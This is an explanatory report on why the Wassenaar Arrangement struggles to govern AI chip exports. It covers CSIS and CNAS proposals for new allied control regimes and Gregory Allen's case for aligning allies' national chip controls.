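# CSIS and CNAS Proposals for an Allied Technology Control Regime to Replace or Supplement Wassenaar

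## What is the Wassenaar Arrangement, and why do critics say it cannot govern AI chips?

Under the voluntary Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and agree to control their export. Dual-use goods, such as lasers, machine tools and computer chips, have both civilian and military uses. The arrangement began work in 1996 and has a small secretariat in Vienna. Its members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and most of Europe, but not China. Since 2020, researchers at two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), have argued that it cannot govern the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. They have proposed smaller groups of allies to replace, supplement or bypass it.

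### How export controls work

An export control is a rule that requires a government license before certain goods, software, technology or services go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items. BIS uses four types of control and has applied all of them to chips.

List-based controls depend on the item. An exporter needs a license if the product's technical specifications match an entry on the Commerce Control List and that entry covers the destination. Nvidia's A100, a chip many companies used to train AI models, has needed a license for China since 2022. End-user controls depend on the buyer. In May 2019, BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List of foreign companies and bodies to which exports need a license. End-use controls depend on the purpose. An otherwise unrestricted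 machine part needs a license if the exporter knows it will go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. Controls on services apply to people. An American engineer needs a license to help run such a factory, even without bringing any American product.

The Entity List did not stop Huawei from ordering advanced chips from overseas factories that used American equipment, because those chips never passed through the United States. In 2020 BIS responded with the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), a Cold War tool which extends US controls to some foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of controlled US technology or software. Virtually every maker of advanced chips relies on such technology. As Casey (2023) explained in *Export Controls—International Coordination* for the Congressional Research Service, the United States could therefore reach manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and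 Japan without waiting for their governments to act. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official whom Casey quotes, recalled that some allies resent the reach of US law over their companies, while others privately welcome it because they lack the legal authority or political will to impose such controls themselves.

### From COCOM to Wassenaar

The United States and its allies first coordinated peacetime export controls through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1950, most NATO members, along with Japan and Australia, used it to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc and China. COCOM was not based on a treaty, and its members never published their control lists. A member that wanted to sell a highly controlled item to a communist country needed an exception, which any other member could veto. According to Casey, the United States requested the most exceptions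 and cast the most vetoes. The Soviet Union's collapse removed the shared threat, and the 17 members closed COCOM on March 31, 1994.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, is named after the suburb of The Hague where negotiators agreed on it in December 1995. Its 33 founders included Russia, Poland and Hungary, which had been under COCOM's embargo a few years earlier. The new arrangement had no named target and no power over its members' licensing decisions. John Holum, a senior State Department adviser, told the US Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM." Under the founding text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), the decision to allow or refuse a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", so one member can grant a license that another has refused. For sensitive items, a member that approves a sale another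 has refused in the past three years must notify the rest within 60 days.

To add an entry to the control list, a member government submits a proposal, which specialists in the Experts Group review before making a recommendation. The Plenary, which normally meets once a year, in December, then decides only by consensus, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. Any one of the 42 members can therefore block a proposal. Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch estimated in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* that adding a technology can take up to three years.

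Even after members agree on a new entry, it has no legal force until governments write it into national law, which can take longer than the negotiation. In 2013 France and Britain secured entries on hacking software and network surveillance equipment. The United States worried that the wording would severely hinder legitimate security research and negotiated changes in 2016 and 2017. The US Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish its rule until October 2021, eight years after the original agreement, and Russia had no evident part in that delay.

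### The October 2022 controls and the rule against targeting

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced controls outside Wassenaar that restricted China's access to supercomputing capabilities, chipmaking equipment and the most advanced chips. In CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige described the equipment rule as a ban on machines with US components that would let Chinese firms make chips smaller than 14 nanometers. (The figure labels a generation of chip technology, with lower numbers for more advanced ones.) Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, defended the controls on military grounds, citing hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance.

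At first the United States acted alone. In CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, repeated a colleague's remark that unilateral controls are like damming half a river. The United States then reached separate understandings with Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, outside Wassenaar.

Wassenaar's list had no entries to match the new American restrictions, but adding them would not have been enough. An entry describes an item and leaves each government to decide who may buy it, whereas the American rule named a country and aimed to hold back part of its industry, including commercial customers. Wassenaar's founding text allows neither aim, because the arrangement may not be directed against any state or group of states and may not impede genuine civil transactions.

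Wassenaar also commits its members to cooperate in keeping dual-use goods from military end-uses when a state's behavior becomes "a cause for serious concern". A government could argue that this clause covers AI chips because China's policy is to merge civilian and military technology. It would still have to persuade the 41 other members, including Russia. The clause also covers only military uses, and the same data center can serve both an army and an online shop. Wassenaar's ban on targeting particular countries still allows a member to refuse every application to export to China under its own law, but it prevents the 42 members from adopting that refusal as common policy.

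Many in China still believe the arrangement targets their country. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), an article for the arrangement's 30th anniversary, reported that it is seen in China as hostile and humiliating, and that China's exclusion has helped push Beijing toward self-reliance in defense technology.

### Russia's veto

Critics most often point to Russia's membership. Reinsch wrote for CSIS in 2023 that it had made consensus on anything "virtually impossible". COCOM also worked by consensus, so the complaint is more about which countries now have a vote than about the voting rule.

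The plenaries since then show that Reinsch overstated the point. In December 2024 members adopted new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). They also clarified an entry on epitaxy-covered substrates, the wafers with a thin layer of grown crystal on which manufacturers build some chips. A year later they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, and dropped certain temperature sensors as militarily insignificant. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) does not name any chips. Neither chair reported any item specific to AI. The next plenary, the anniversary meeting, is due in Vienna in December 2026, and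 no outcome was public by December 5.

These statements give only examples of changes, so they could have left out a minor chip entry. European law offers a better check. In September 2026, the European Commission added some advanced computing chips to the EU's dual-use list, along with equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on a chip. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the update combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with "additional commitments" that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The additions took effect on November 20.

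AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a vendor of export compliance software, places the EU's new chip entries under 3A501 and the chipmaking equipment under 3B501. The EU uses this "500 series" for items that the multilateral regimes have not agreed to control, a practice that began with the update covered in Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's note of November 2025. EU governments were therefore willing to control these chips and tools, but Wassenaar as a whole had not agreed to. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so the public record does not identify who objected. Russia is the most likely objector, and European industry groups assume so. The VDMA, which represents German and other European engineering firms, has urged governments to adopt the proposals that members discuss at Wassenaar even if Russia vetoes them.

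Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and improvising one to remove Russia would need the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. Russia is also unlikely to leave voluntarily. Junusova and Reinsch observed for CSIS that membership gives it international standing and lets it block proposals that would harm its security or economy. They found few precedents for excluding a member from other organizations. One was the 2016 suspension of Venezuela from Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Other members might also side with Russia or leave with it, and Reinsch expected the arrangement to lose three or four members if it expelled Russia. Some governments have instead looked at going ahead without Russia's agreement, an approach they call "Wassenaar minus one".

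### National enforcement and missing members

Even without Russia, Wassenaar would have no means of making its members comply. Shivakumar, Wessner and Tomoshige argued in a CSIS analysis that the concept of dual use is part of the problem. So many harmless technologies have some military application, they wrote, that governments hesitate to restrict their own exporters on such vague grounds. They cited Reinsch's account of Project 909, a Chinese program in the 1990s to build a domestic chip industry. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold sensitive equipment to China while US regulators were still discussing whether American companies could. In 2001 the US Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the multilateral control regimes, partly because it had no rule against members undercutting one another.

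Like Wassenaar, COCOM had no formal means of enforcement, and each member applied the controls through its own law. But COCOM's members could restrain a government that wanted to sell by refusing it an exception, and Wassenaar's founders left that power out. A new group that chose friendlier members without restoring this power would have the same weakness.

The CSIS paper also objects that Taiwan, Israel and Singapore are outside Wassenaar although all three have substantial chip industries. Taiwan's absence matters most because its factories make most of the world's leading AI chips. But all three maintain controls similar to Wassenaar's, which weakens the objection. As non-members, they have no say over the control list and don't receive the confidential reports on sales and refusals that members exchange. To gain either, they would have to be admitted, which also requires consensus and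 therefore Russia's agreement.

Junusova and Reinsch estimated that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, and that nearly 150 have weak oversight. A chip legally exported from a country with strict controls can therefore pass through many countries with weak ones. Any arrangement of allies would face this problem, however well its members agreed.

### The case for keeping Wassenaar

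Many governments base their export laws on the Wassenaar list. The EU compiles most of its dual-use list from the decisions of Wassenaar and three other regimes, and every addition to the EU list creates a license requirement in all member states. Casey noted that some countries' laws permit only controls that have a basis in an international effort, such as an agreed list. Junusova and Reinsch warned that dissolving the arrangement could undermine these laws, and that most governments would find it impractical to replace it with a new institution.

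Countries outside the 42 members also use the list. In *General Debate Statement*, an address to Arms Trade Treaty member states, Molnár (2026) called the list a "public good" that any country may use, and reported regular discussions with 45 non-member partners. György Molnár heads the Wassenaar secretariat and has reason to praise its work, but similar controls in Taiwan, Israel and Singapore support his claim. Even Reinsch, who prefers small groups of producer countries, counted the existing structure, secretariat and list as advantages over starting from nothing.

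European practice partly supports that view. The EU's new chip controls go beyond what Wassenaar's 42 members have agreed, but they use the same category number for electronics. The first digit of the EU entry 3A501 marks it as electronics, which is also Category 3 on the Wassenaar list. Exporters who know the Wassenaar list can therefore find the new entries where they expect them.

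## What new regimes have been proposed, and could they be formed?

The case for smaller groups of allies began as a warning against unilateral US controls. In CNAS's *Export Controls Will Become More Effective When They Include Plurilateral Controls* (2020), Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, argued that a unilateral security control works only when the item gives a military or intelligence advantage that is inherent or hard to find elsewhere. Otherwise, foreign companies have a reason to make the item themselves, and American industry loses the target country's business to them. Wolf wanted Washington either to put more resources into the multilateral regimes where they moved too slowly or to add "plurilateral" agreements among the countries able to make the item.

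CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (December 2020) judged that controls on dual-use goods still worked "reasonably well" when countries applied them together, as through Wassenaar. Its greater concern was the fall in the US share of world research and development spending, from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2018, which left fewer technologies that Washington could withhold by itself. By June 2023, however, participants in a policy lab run by CNAS (2023) were asking how effective the existing frameworks were against illiberal uses of technology.

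### From plurilateral controls to "COCOM's daughter"

Wolf returned to the idea in January 2022 in a paper with Emily Kilcrease of CNAS and the lawyer Jasper Helder. *Areas and Priorities for US and EU Export Control Cooperation* defined a plurilateral control as one that several countries agree on and implement together, each under its own law, outside the multilateral regimes. Such controls therefore depend on what national laws allow, and European law allowed little. An EU member state could control an unlisted dual-use item for reasons of public security or human rights, but governments had rarely used this power. EU law also defines dual-use items by their military applications, which leaves it unclear whether purely civilian goods can be controlled. The European Commission could not order member states to go beyond the regimes' lists unless they all agreed to change the law, so the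 United States would have to persuade European governments one by one.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine a month later made such cooperation look much easier. Casey recorded that 37 countries committed to controls on Russia and Belarus substantially similar to the American ones. In return, the United States excluded them from the extraterritorial rules it applied to other countries.

Wolf and Emily Weinstein, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted to make this cooperation permanent. Their article "COCOM's daughter?", in the trade journal WorldECR (2022), proposed a fifth regime alongside Wassenaar and the three that cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology. Its members, a core group of "techno-democracies", would adopt the ordinary military controls that Russia can block elsewhere, and would also restrict goods, buyers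 and uses that the older regimes cannot cover. Wolf and Weinstein wanted the regime to address China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, weak allied supply chains, the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights, and Chinese and Russian policies that turn civilian technology to military use.

Each member would need legal authority to control unlisted items and to act against named countries, including China and Russia. Each would also have to fund its export control agency much better, align its licensing policy with other members' policies and cooperate on enforcement. In exchange, members would remove many restrictions on trade among themselves, and most US extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports.

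Wolf and Weinstein expected that trying to do all this at once would fail. They suggested that governments first write down what they had already agreed on Russia, then sign a charter, then prove the idea with one new set of controls. The most likely candidate was a common rule on sales of unlisted goods to military users in countries under arms embargoes, because the United States and several allies already had versions of such a rule.

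The article does not specify which countries would found the regime, what voting rule it would use, or whether one member could block another's sale. COCOM members had that power, which made COCOM stricter than Wassenaar.

### The CSIS designs

In a CSIS paper written in the weeks after the October 2022 controls, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige proposed a coalition organized around the chip supply chain. It would include Taiwan, Israel and Singapore. Members would share information about their controls, notify one another of exports in advance and agree which items to keep from China's high-end chip sector. They would maintain joint customs checks and verify end users. Access to American software and tools would give companies a strong reason to comply. Shivakumar and colleagues expected such measures to replace Wassenaar, whereas Wolf and Weinstein wanted to keep it.

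The proposed coalition needed a common control list, but the United States did not have a clear one to offer. BIS had identified 14 broad areas of advanced technology in 2018, but four years later it had still not settled the exact requirements for some of them. Advance notice is also weaker than a veto, because it gives the other members time to object to a sale but no power to prevent it.

In *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, Benson and Mouradian weighed five options and found no clear best choice because each promising one had obvious drawbacks. They still argued for an Economic and Technology Security Regime, which would combine export controls with investment screening, other trade tools, and cooperation on supply chains and industrial strategy. This broad scope would give governments more to offer one another in negotiations, but it would also involve more ministries,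 and probably more parliaments, before anyone could sign.

The last CSIS design, a Regime on Critical and Emerging Technologies, came out of a series on export controls by the center's international business program. Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich proposed it in *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, which CSIS introduced on March 5, 2024 (*Report Launch*, 2024). The regime would have three pillars, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (*New Export Control Regime Proposed for Critical Technologies*). Under the first two, members would agree on rules for governing and using the technologies and coordinate state investment to avoid duplicating subsidies. The third would consist of small export control regimes, one for each type of technology, made up of the countries with a significant role in it. The report covered quantum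 technology, semiconductors, biotechnology, AI and telecommunications.

Reinsch had argued for these "mini-regimes" in an earlier CSIS commentary. Only a few countries produce the most sophisticated technologies, so a small group can include every important supplier and still reach consensus. Reinsch acknowledged that chipmaking tools were an unusually favorable example, since the other producers were few and all allies. AI models suit a mini-regime much less well because China is a leading producer.

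The table compares the export control provisions of these designs with the license exception that the United States introduced in 2024. It omits Benson and Mouradian's regime, which covers much more than export controls.

| Design | Members | Scope | Decisions | Target | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's plurilateral controls | Countries able to make the item | Particular items | Agreement, then national law | Varies; China is the main case | National agencies |
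| Wolf and Weinstein's fifth regime | Core group of techno-democracies | Items, buyers and uses outside existing regimes | Joint; no voting rule proposed | Mainly China and Russia | National agencies with more power and money |
| Shivakumar, Wessner and Tomoshige's coalition | Chip producers, including Taiwan, Israel and Singapore | Advanced chips and equipment | Common list; no voting rule proposed | China's high-end chip sector | Joint customs and end-user checks |
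| Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich's sectoral regimes | Main producers of each technology | One technology per group | Consensus among a few states | Mainly China | National controls |
| US license exception | Countries with equivalent controls | 24 technologies in 2024 | BIS decides who qualifies | No named country | National controls |

### "Wassenaar minus one" and the license exception

Governments have preferred to adapt existing arrangements. US and EU officials discussed "Wassenaar minus one", which would mean either expelling Russia or going ahead without it, at their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024 but reached no conclusion. A European Commission white paper proposed a legal framework that would let EU states adopt controls discussed at Wassenaar even after a Russian veto, according to Junusova and Reinsch's CSIS paper. EU ministers reviewed the idea in May 2024 and asked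 for further analysis. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to go further and set up its own export control regime.

The EU has since come close to the Commission's version by adding entries for chips and chipmaking tools to its control list. Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder had thought it unlikely that EU members would go beyond the regimes' lists together, but they have now done so for these items. Russia is still a voting member of Wassenaar, but it can no longer block these items from the EU list.

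The United States rewarded countries that adopted matching controls. On September 6, 2024, BIS tightened its rules on quantum computing, semiconductor equipment, 3D printing and a transistor design used in the most advanced chips. It also created a license exception, so exporters don't need individual licenses to send these items to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified at the time: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all of them. Junusova and Reinsch described the resulting system as a de facto multilateral regime.

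It is a regime without meetings, votes or a common secretariat. The figures of 11 and 24 date from 2024, and the EU's newer entries could give more member states a claim to equivalence, which BIS would have to decide.

### One new machine, three routes

Suppose an American company and a Japanese rival each develop a new etching tool, a machine that cuts circuit patterns into a wafer. Washington wants to keep both tools out of China's advanced chip factories.

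Under Wassenaar, the United States would submit a proposal to the Experts Group and then wait for the December plenary. Any of the 42 members could block it. Junusova and Reinsch estimate that the process could take up to three years, and governments would then have to write the entry into national law. Japan could still license a sale to China that the United States would have refused.

A sectoral regime would include only the countries that make such tools, so Russia would have no say. Japan would have considerable influence, because a control it didn't join would leave the Chinese market to its company. The nearest precedent is the separate understanding on chipmaking equipment. The United States announced its controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands had both announced theirs by the end of March 2023. Agreement on a technology with a dozen producers would probably take longer.

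With the license exception, BIS could act as soon as its own rule was ready, and no foreign government could stop it. The American company would need a license to sell the tool to China. It would also need one for any other country the rule covered, until that country adopted an equivalent control and BIS recognized it. Japanese chipmakers would like to buy the American tool without that paperwork, which gives Tokyo a reason to adopt an equivalent control. If Tokyo declined, the Japanese company could go on selling to China unless Washington resorted to the FDPR. Partners also adopt controls on their own schedules. In 2024, France introduced its new national controls in February and Norway in October.

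The exception is therefore the fastest of the three to start, but it guarantees the least about what Japan will do. A sectoral regime is slower and is worth the wait only if the main producers agree.

### What it takes to found a regime

In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, James Lewis draws requirements for a new regime from the negotiations that produced Wassenaar. One is that the regime must address a problem all its founders see as their own. In Lewis's view, preserving America's technological lead does not qualify, and decoupling from China has limited appeal in Europe and parts of Asia. He considers China's predatory trade practices, theft of intellectual property and coercion a better justification.

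Lewis also wanted to rethink what to control, because Wassenaar grew out of 1980s ideas about hardware and performance thresholds, while software and research now matter more. Lewis argued that membership should be small and limited to countries that make the technology and share political principles. The proposal should begin with a presidential announcement, followed at once by a white paper on members, meetings and scope. Other governments should share the leading roles, as the Dutch, Norwegians and Germans did when they chaired the Wassenaar talks. The package should also offer partners something besides restrictions, such as cooperation on intelligence or new technologies.

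Lewis suggested using these steps to measure progress because most of them are public. The license exception does poorly by that measure. It came from the Commerce Department as a regulation, and the official who explained it was an assistant secretary, a rank Lewis thought too junior to bring governments to consensus. Lewis had hoped for an agreement before January 2025. In September 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) still described the allied effort as neither multilateral nor institutionalized.

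Congress was not the obstacle to forming a new regime. In February 2023, Wolf (2023) asked senators in *Prepared Remarks of Kevin Wolf* to support the administration's efforts to create one. That September, WorldECR (2023) reported that members of Congress had introduced legislation encouraging the government to explore creating a COCOM-like body directed at China with the EU.

Lewis wrote that countries will not sign a binding agreement or give the United States COCOM-style vetoes, a judgment that limits every design in the table. He thought they might accept something like the Missile Technology Control Regime, with a political agreement, shared norms and a common list. If he is right, each government would still decide its own sales, as under Wassenaar. *Reforming Export Control Regimes* argues that reformers have concentrated on institutional design and membership, and paid too little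 attention to the processes that shape how a regime performs.

### What COCOM suggests about a successor

Even COCOM's veto did not stop its members from weakening or breaking its controls. Lind and Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, write in the *Texas National Security Review* that exceptions ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. As the United States asked for more exceptions, so did its partners, and some members ignored the rules altogether. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

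The controls also tended to spread. A 1976 Pentagon-backed study, the Bucy Report, shifted American attention from finished products to the know-how behind them, which has far more civilian uses. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in shops. Allies resented this, and resented American attempts to control their companies even more. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European firms working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the firms to ignore Washington and honor their contracts.

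Lind and Mastanduno believe that conditions are worse today in three respects. The Soviet Union threatened all of COCOM's members, whereas the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10 percent of COCOM countries' total trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. COCOM's decisions applied to all members, while the United States now negotiates with each government separately. They conclude that Washington should not build "COCOM's daughter", because a formal regime would force allies to choose sides. A country such as South Korea might refuse to join, and the United States would then have to threaten it with secondary sanctions.

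The first two differences count against a new regime, but the third counts in favor of one. When Washington announced its controls before its partners did, Chinese companies used the gap to stockpile chips and lithography machines. Simultaneous decisions would have closed that gap. Lind and Mastanduno accept that a formal regime could harmonize controls and improve enforcement, but they expect the political drawbacks to be greater. They also cite Philip Hanson, a leading scholar of Soviet technology imports, who found that COCOM's embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

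Vaughan and Feng (2022) argue in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* that a coalition has to be broad enough to stop China from buying through third countries and strict enough to slow its progress. But each country that joins to broaden the coalition has its own trade with China to protect, which makes strict rules harder to agree on.

### Naming China

Many allies are more willing to restrict sales to China than to say publicly that China is the target. When the United States and the EU issued their first joint statement on export controls in 2021, they mentioned the civil-military fusion policies "of certain actors" without naming a country. Junusova and Reinsch found that European experts worried that Beijing would see an openly anti-Chinese regime as a provocation and that trade and investment would suffer. Japan has also avoided mentioning China in its controls.

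This makes Wolf and Weinstein's entry requirements harder to meet than they look, because every member would need the authority to act against China by name. A common list of goods is easier, since the EU's new chip entries name no country, yet each government can use them to refuse a sale to a Chinese buyer. Ordinary goods are the difficulty because they are too widespread to list, so governments can restrict them only by identifying the buyer or the use.

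European institutions also cause delays. Washington can impose controls quickly through a strong federal executive, as CEPA's *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield* points out, and the EU has no equivalent. The German institute SWP noted that member states would first have to decide how closely to align with the United States, if at all.

### The proposers' answers

Wolf and Weinstein anticipated much of this. They conceded in WorldECR that China would be a far more complex case than Russia, since few issues are as clear as an invasion. They therefore wanted to proceed in stages and to start early. Most legislatures change export control laws slowly, and the cooperation over Ukraine could fade before governments made it permanent. Even without a new regime, they expected pressure for action to continue and to produce blunter unilateral rules that would hurt industry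 more.

Wolf and Weinstein also answered the charge that a regime would divide the allies. They would exempt members from most of the American rules that reach into other countries, which cause much of the resentment that Lind and Mastanduno describe. Export Compliance Daily's *New Export Control Regime Could Reduce Trade Tensions, Counter China, Professor Says* (2022) reported that a professor named Dallas made a similar point to a congressional commission, saying that it is unilateral controls that "alienate our closest allies".

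However, the offer's value depends on whether the United States keeps its word. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes American controls as increasingly unilateral and even negotiable in trade deals. A government that had changed its laws and given up sales to China would want some assurance that the United States would not drop the same control in its next deal with China.

Reinsch's sectoral regimes would require less of their members than a broad regime. A country could join a group on etching tools without taking a general position on China, so Lind and Mastanduno's warning about forcing allies to choose applies less. Reinsch's plan still needs every major producer to take part, and South Korea or the Netherlands could refuse a narrow agreement for the same commercial reasons as a broad one.

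## How does Gregory Allen think allies should align their chip controls?

Gregory Allen, a senior adviser at CSIS and a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI, wants allied governments to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment through their own national laws. He does not call for a new regime in his main papers and testimony. He asks what powers each government already has and why it has done less than the United States.

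### Chokepoints that the United States does not hold

Allen first set out his view in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published days after the October 2022 controls. He identified four chokepoints where American companies were dominant: AI chip designs, chip design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components inside that equipment. A chokepoint is a stage of production that a few suppliers dominate, so a buyer they refuse cannot buy elsewhere.

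The controls combined four restrictions because China could have worked around any one alone. If Washington had only stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, Chinese AI companies would have bought from Chinese designers, and the new revenue would have helped those designers catch up. So BIS also blocked the designers from using American software and foreign factories, Chinese factories from buying American machines, and Chinese toolmakers from buying American parts.

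Allen supported the policy but called it "fundamentally unilateral" and listed the lack of allied participation as one of its gaps. He thought the 2022 controls on Russia had succeeded largely because every major chip-producing country except China took part. In *China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), his testimony to a congressional commission, he added a fifth aim to the original four: keeping China from replacing American technology by working with US allies.

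The best example of a chokepoint outside the United States is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading maker of processors, reportedly ordered one in April 2018. The first Trump administration then persuaded the Dutch government to restrict their export, reportedly by showing Dutch leaders classified intelligence. In *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen said that SMIC had since spent years stuck at the 7-nanometer generation. He thought that with such equipment, Chinese chipmakers might have been at or near parity with the world's leaders.

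ASML in turn depends on German suppliers, including the optics company Zeiss. Japanese companies matter more for other kinds of machines. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* put the combined American, Japanese and Dutch share of advanced equipment sales at nearly 90 percent. An agreement among these three governments could therefore cover most of the market, but if one of them stayed out, China would still have a major supplier.

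Allen told The Wire China that the title of his 2022 paper said "choking off" rather than "crushing" because the controls were meant to limit China's future capacity. Such a policy takes years to work, which also gives foreign suppliers time to replace American ones.

### What allied law allows

In *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (March 2025), Allen and Isaac Goldston, then a research associate at CSIS, compared American legal powers with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They based the comparison on the four types of control that BIS applies to chips, which cover items, buyers, uses and services.

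They found that allies can generally restrict chips and equipment that no multilateral regime has listed. The Netherlands did so under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers unlisted goods, and Japan did so under a foreign trade law first passed in 1949. Allies have much narrower powers to control buyers, uses and services. The table shows these powers as of March 2025.

| Government | Items outside the regimes | Named buyers | Uses and services |
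|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including rules for China alone | Yes, through the Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses and advanced chip production in China |
| Netherlands and Germany | Yes, for all destinations | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and, for goods, cyber surveillance |
| Japan | Yes, for all destinations | Mainly buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction | Mainly weapons of mass destruction |
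| South Korea | Potentially, since a 2024 amendment | Buyers under UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of equipment for China | Yes, through its own entity list | Weapons of mass destruction; separate laws limit technical work for China |

No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the FDPR. Without one, a company can escape a country's export controls by moving production abroad. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licenses to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, where they didn't need a Japanese export license.

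Allies, with the partial exception of Taiwan, also lack rules that cover every buyer in China. The United States learned the value of such rules after 2015, when it stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese centers that built supercomputers for the military, but shell companies bought the chips instead. In his 2022 CSIS paper, Allen wrote that one of the centers, the National University of Defense Technology, went on to build new supercomputers with the latest Xeons. Under a countrywide rule, officials don't have to work out which civilian buyers are fronts.

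European governments resist this approach. Dutch ministers describe their policy as "country-neutral", and German officials told CSIS that only sanctions can single out a country. EU sanctions require unanimity. But a government can come close to a China-wide ban by listing a machine for all destinations and then refusing every application to send it to China. The United States already works this way for advanced chips, telling exporters to expect a refusal. Japan reportedly chose not to adopt a presumption of refusal for its 2023 equipment controls, though not because of any gap in its law.

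### The 2023 deal with Japan and the Netherlands

The main test of Allen's approach is the deal the United States reportedly reached with Japan and the Netherlands in early 2023. In March, the Japanese and Dutch governments announced they would restrict advanced chipmaking equipment, and Japan named 23 types. Allen and Goldston called the result a legitimate breakthrough in coordination but adopted three criticisms that Kevin Wolf had made to the Senate that February.

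Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips, which Americans could not do without a license. Neither government would restrict named Chinese companies the way the Entity List does. The deal also did not specifically target China's own production of chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore keep selling goods and services that their American competitors could not.

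The gap in services mattered because advanced machines need installation, repair and constant adjustment. An engineer's visit can help a factory as much as another machine would. According to Allen and Goldston, SMIC had significant foreign technical advice when it made the 7-nanometer chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone.

Delays also weakened the controls. Japan began enforcing its controls in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September, nine and eleven months after the American announcement. Chinese companies used that time to stockpile equipment. A *Financial Times* analysis of customs data, which Allen and Goldston cite, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

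The rise of more than 70 percent is strong evidence of a rush to buy, but not an exact measure of stockpiling. The totals include older chipmaking machines that the new rules would not have restricted. Allen told senators in 2025 that China was likely to expand chip production massively whatever the United States did, so some of the extra $2.1 billion was probably ordinary investment. But he observed in October 2022 that Chinese companies were already hoarding equipment. If they were doing so that summer, the 2022 figure was also inflated and the comparison understates the effect.

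A lack of legal authority cannot explain the delay, because both governments eventually acted under powers they already had. Allen and Goldston do not settle whether the cause was poor American diplomacy or allied reluctance.

### Authority, capacity and will

Allen and Goldston divide effective export controls into three elements. Authority is the legal power to impose a control, capacity is the staff, money and technology to enforce it, and will is the desire to use both for a particular goal. They make five recommendations, none of which is to create a new regime.

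Allen and Goldston first recommend that allies stop their citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China. The EU and its members can already restrict services related to weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 BIS decided that work on advanced chips in China could fall under its own rule on such weapons. Allen and Goldston want allies to interpret their laws the same way. They also recommend China-specific restrictions on AI chips and related technologies, and allied equivalents of the FDPR, with new legislation if necessary.

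The remaining two recommendations, which also apply to the United States, are that governments impose penalties large enough to deter violations and spend more on licensing and enforcement. In November 2024 BIS fined the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipping wafers to a company on the Entity List. The fine was about 3 percent of the shipments' value. Allen and Goldston suggest that governments also consider personal fines and prison sentences.

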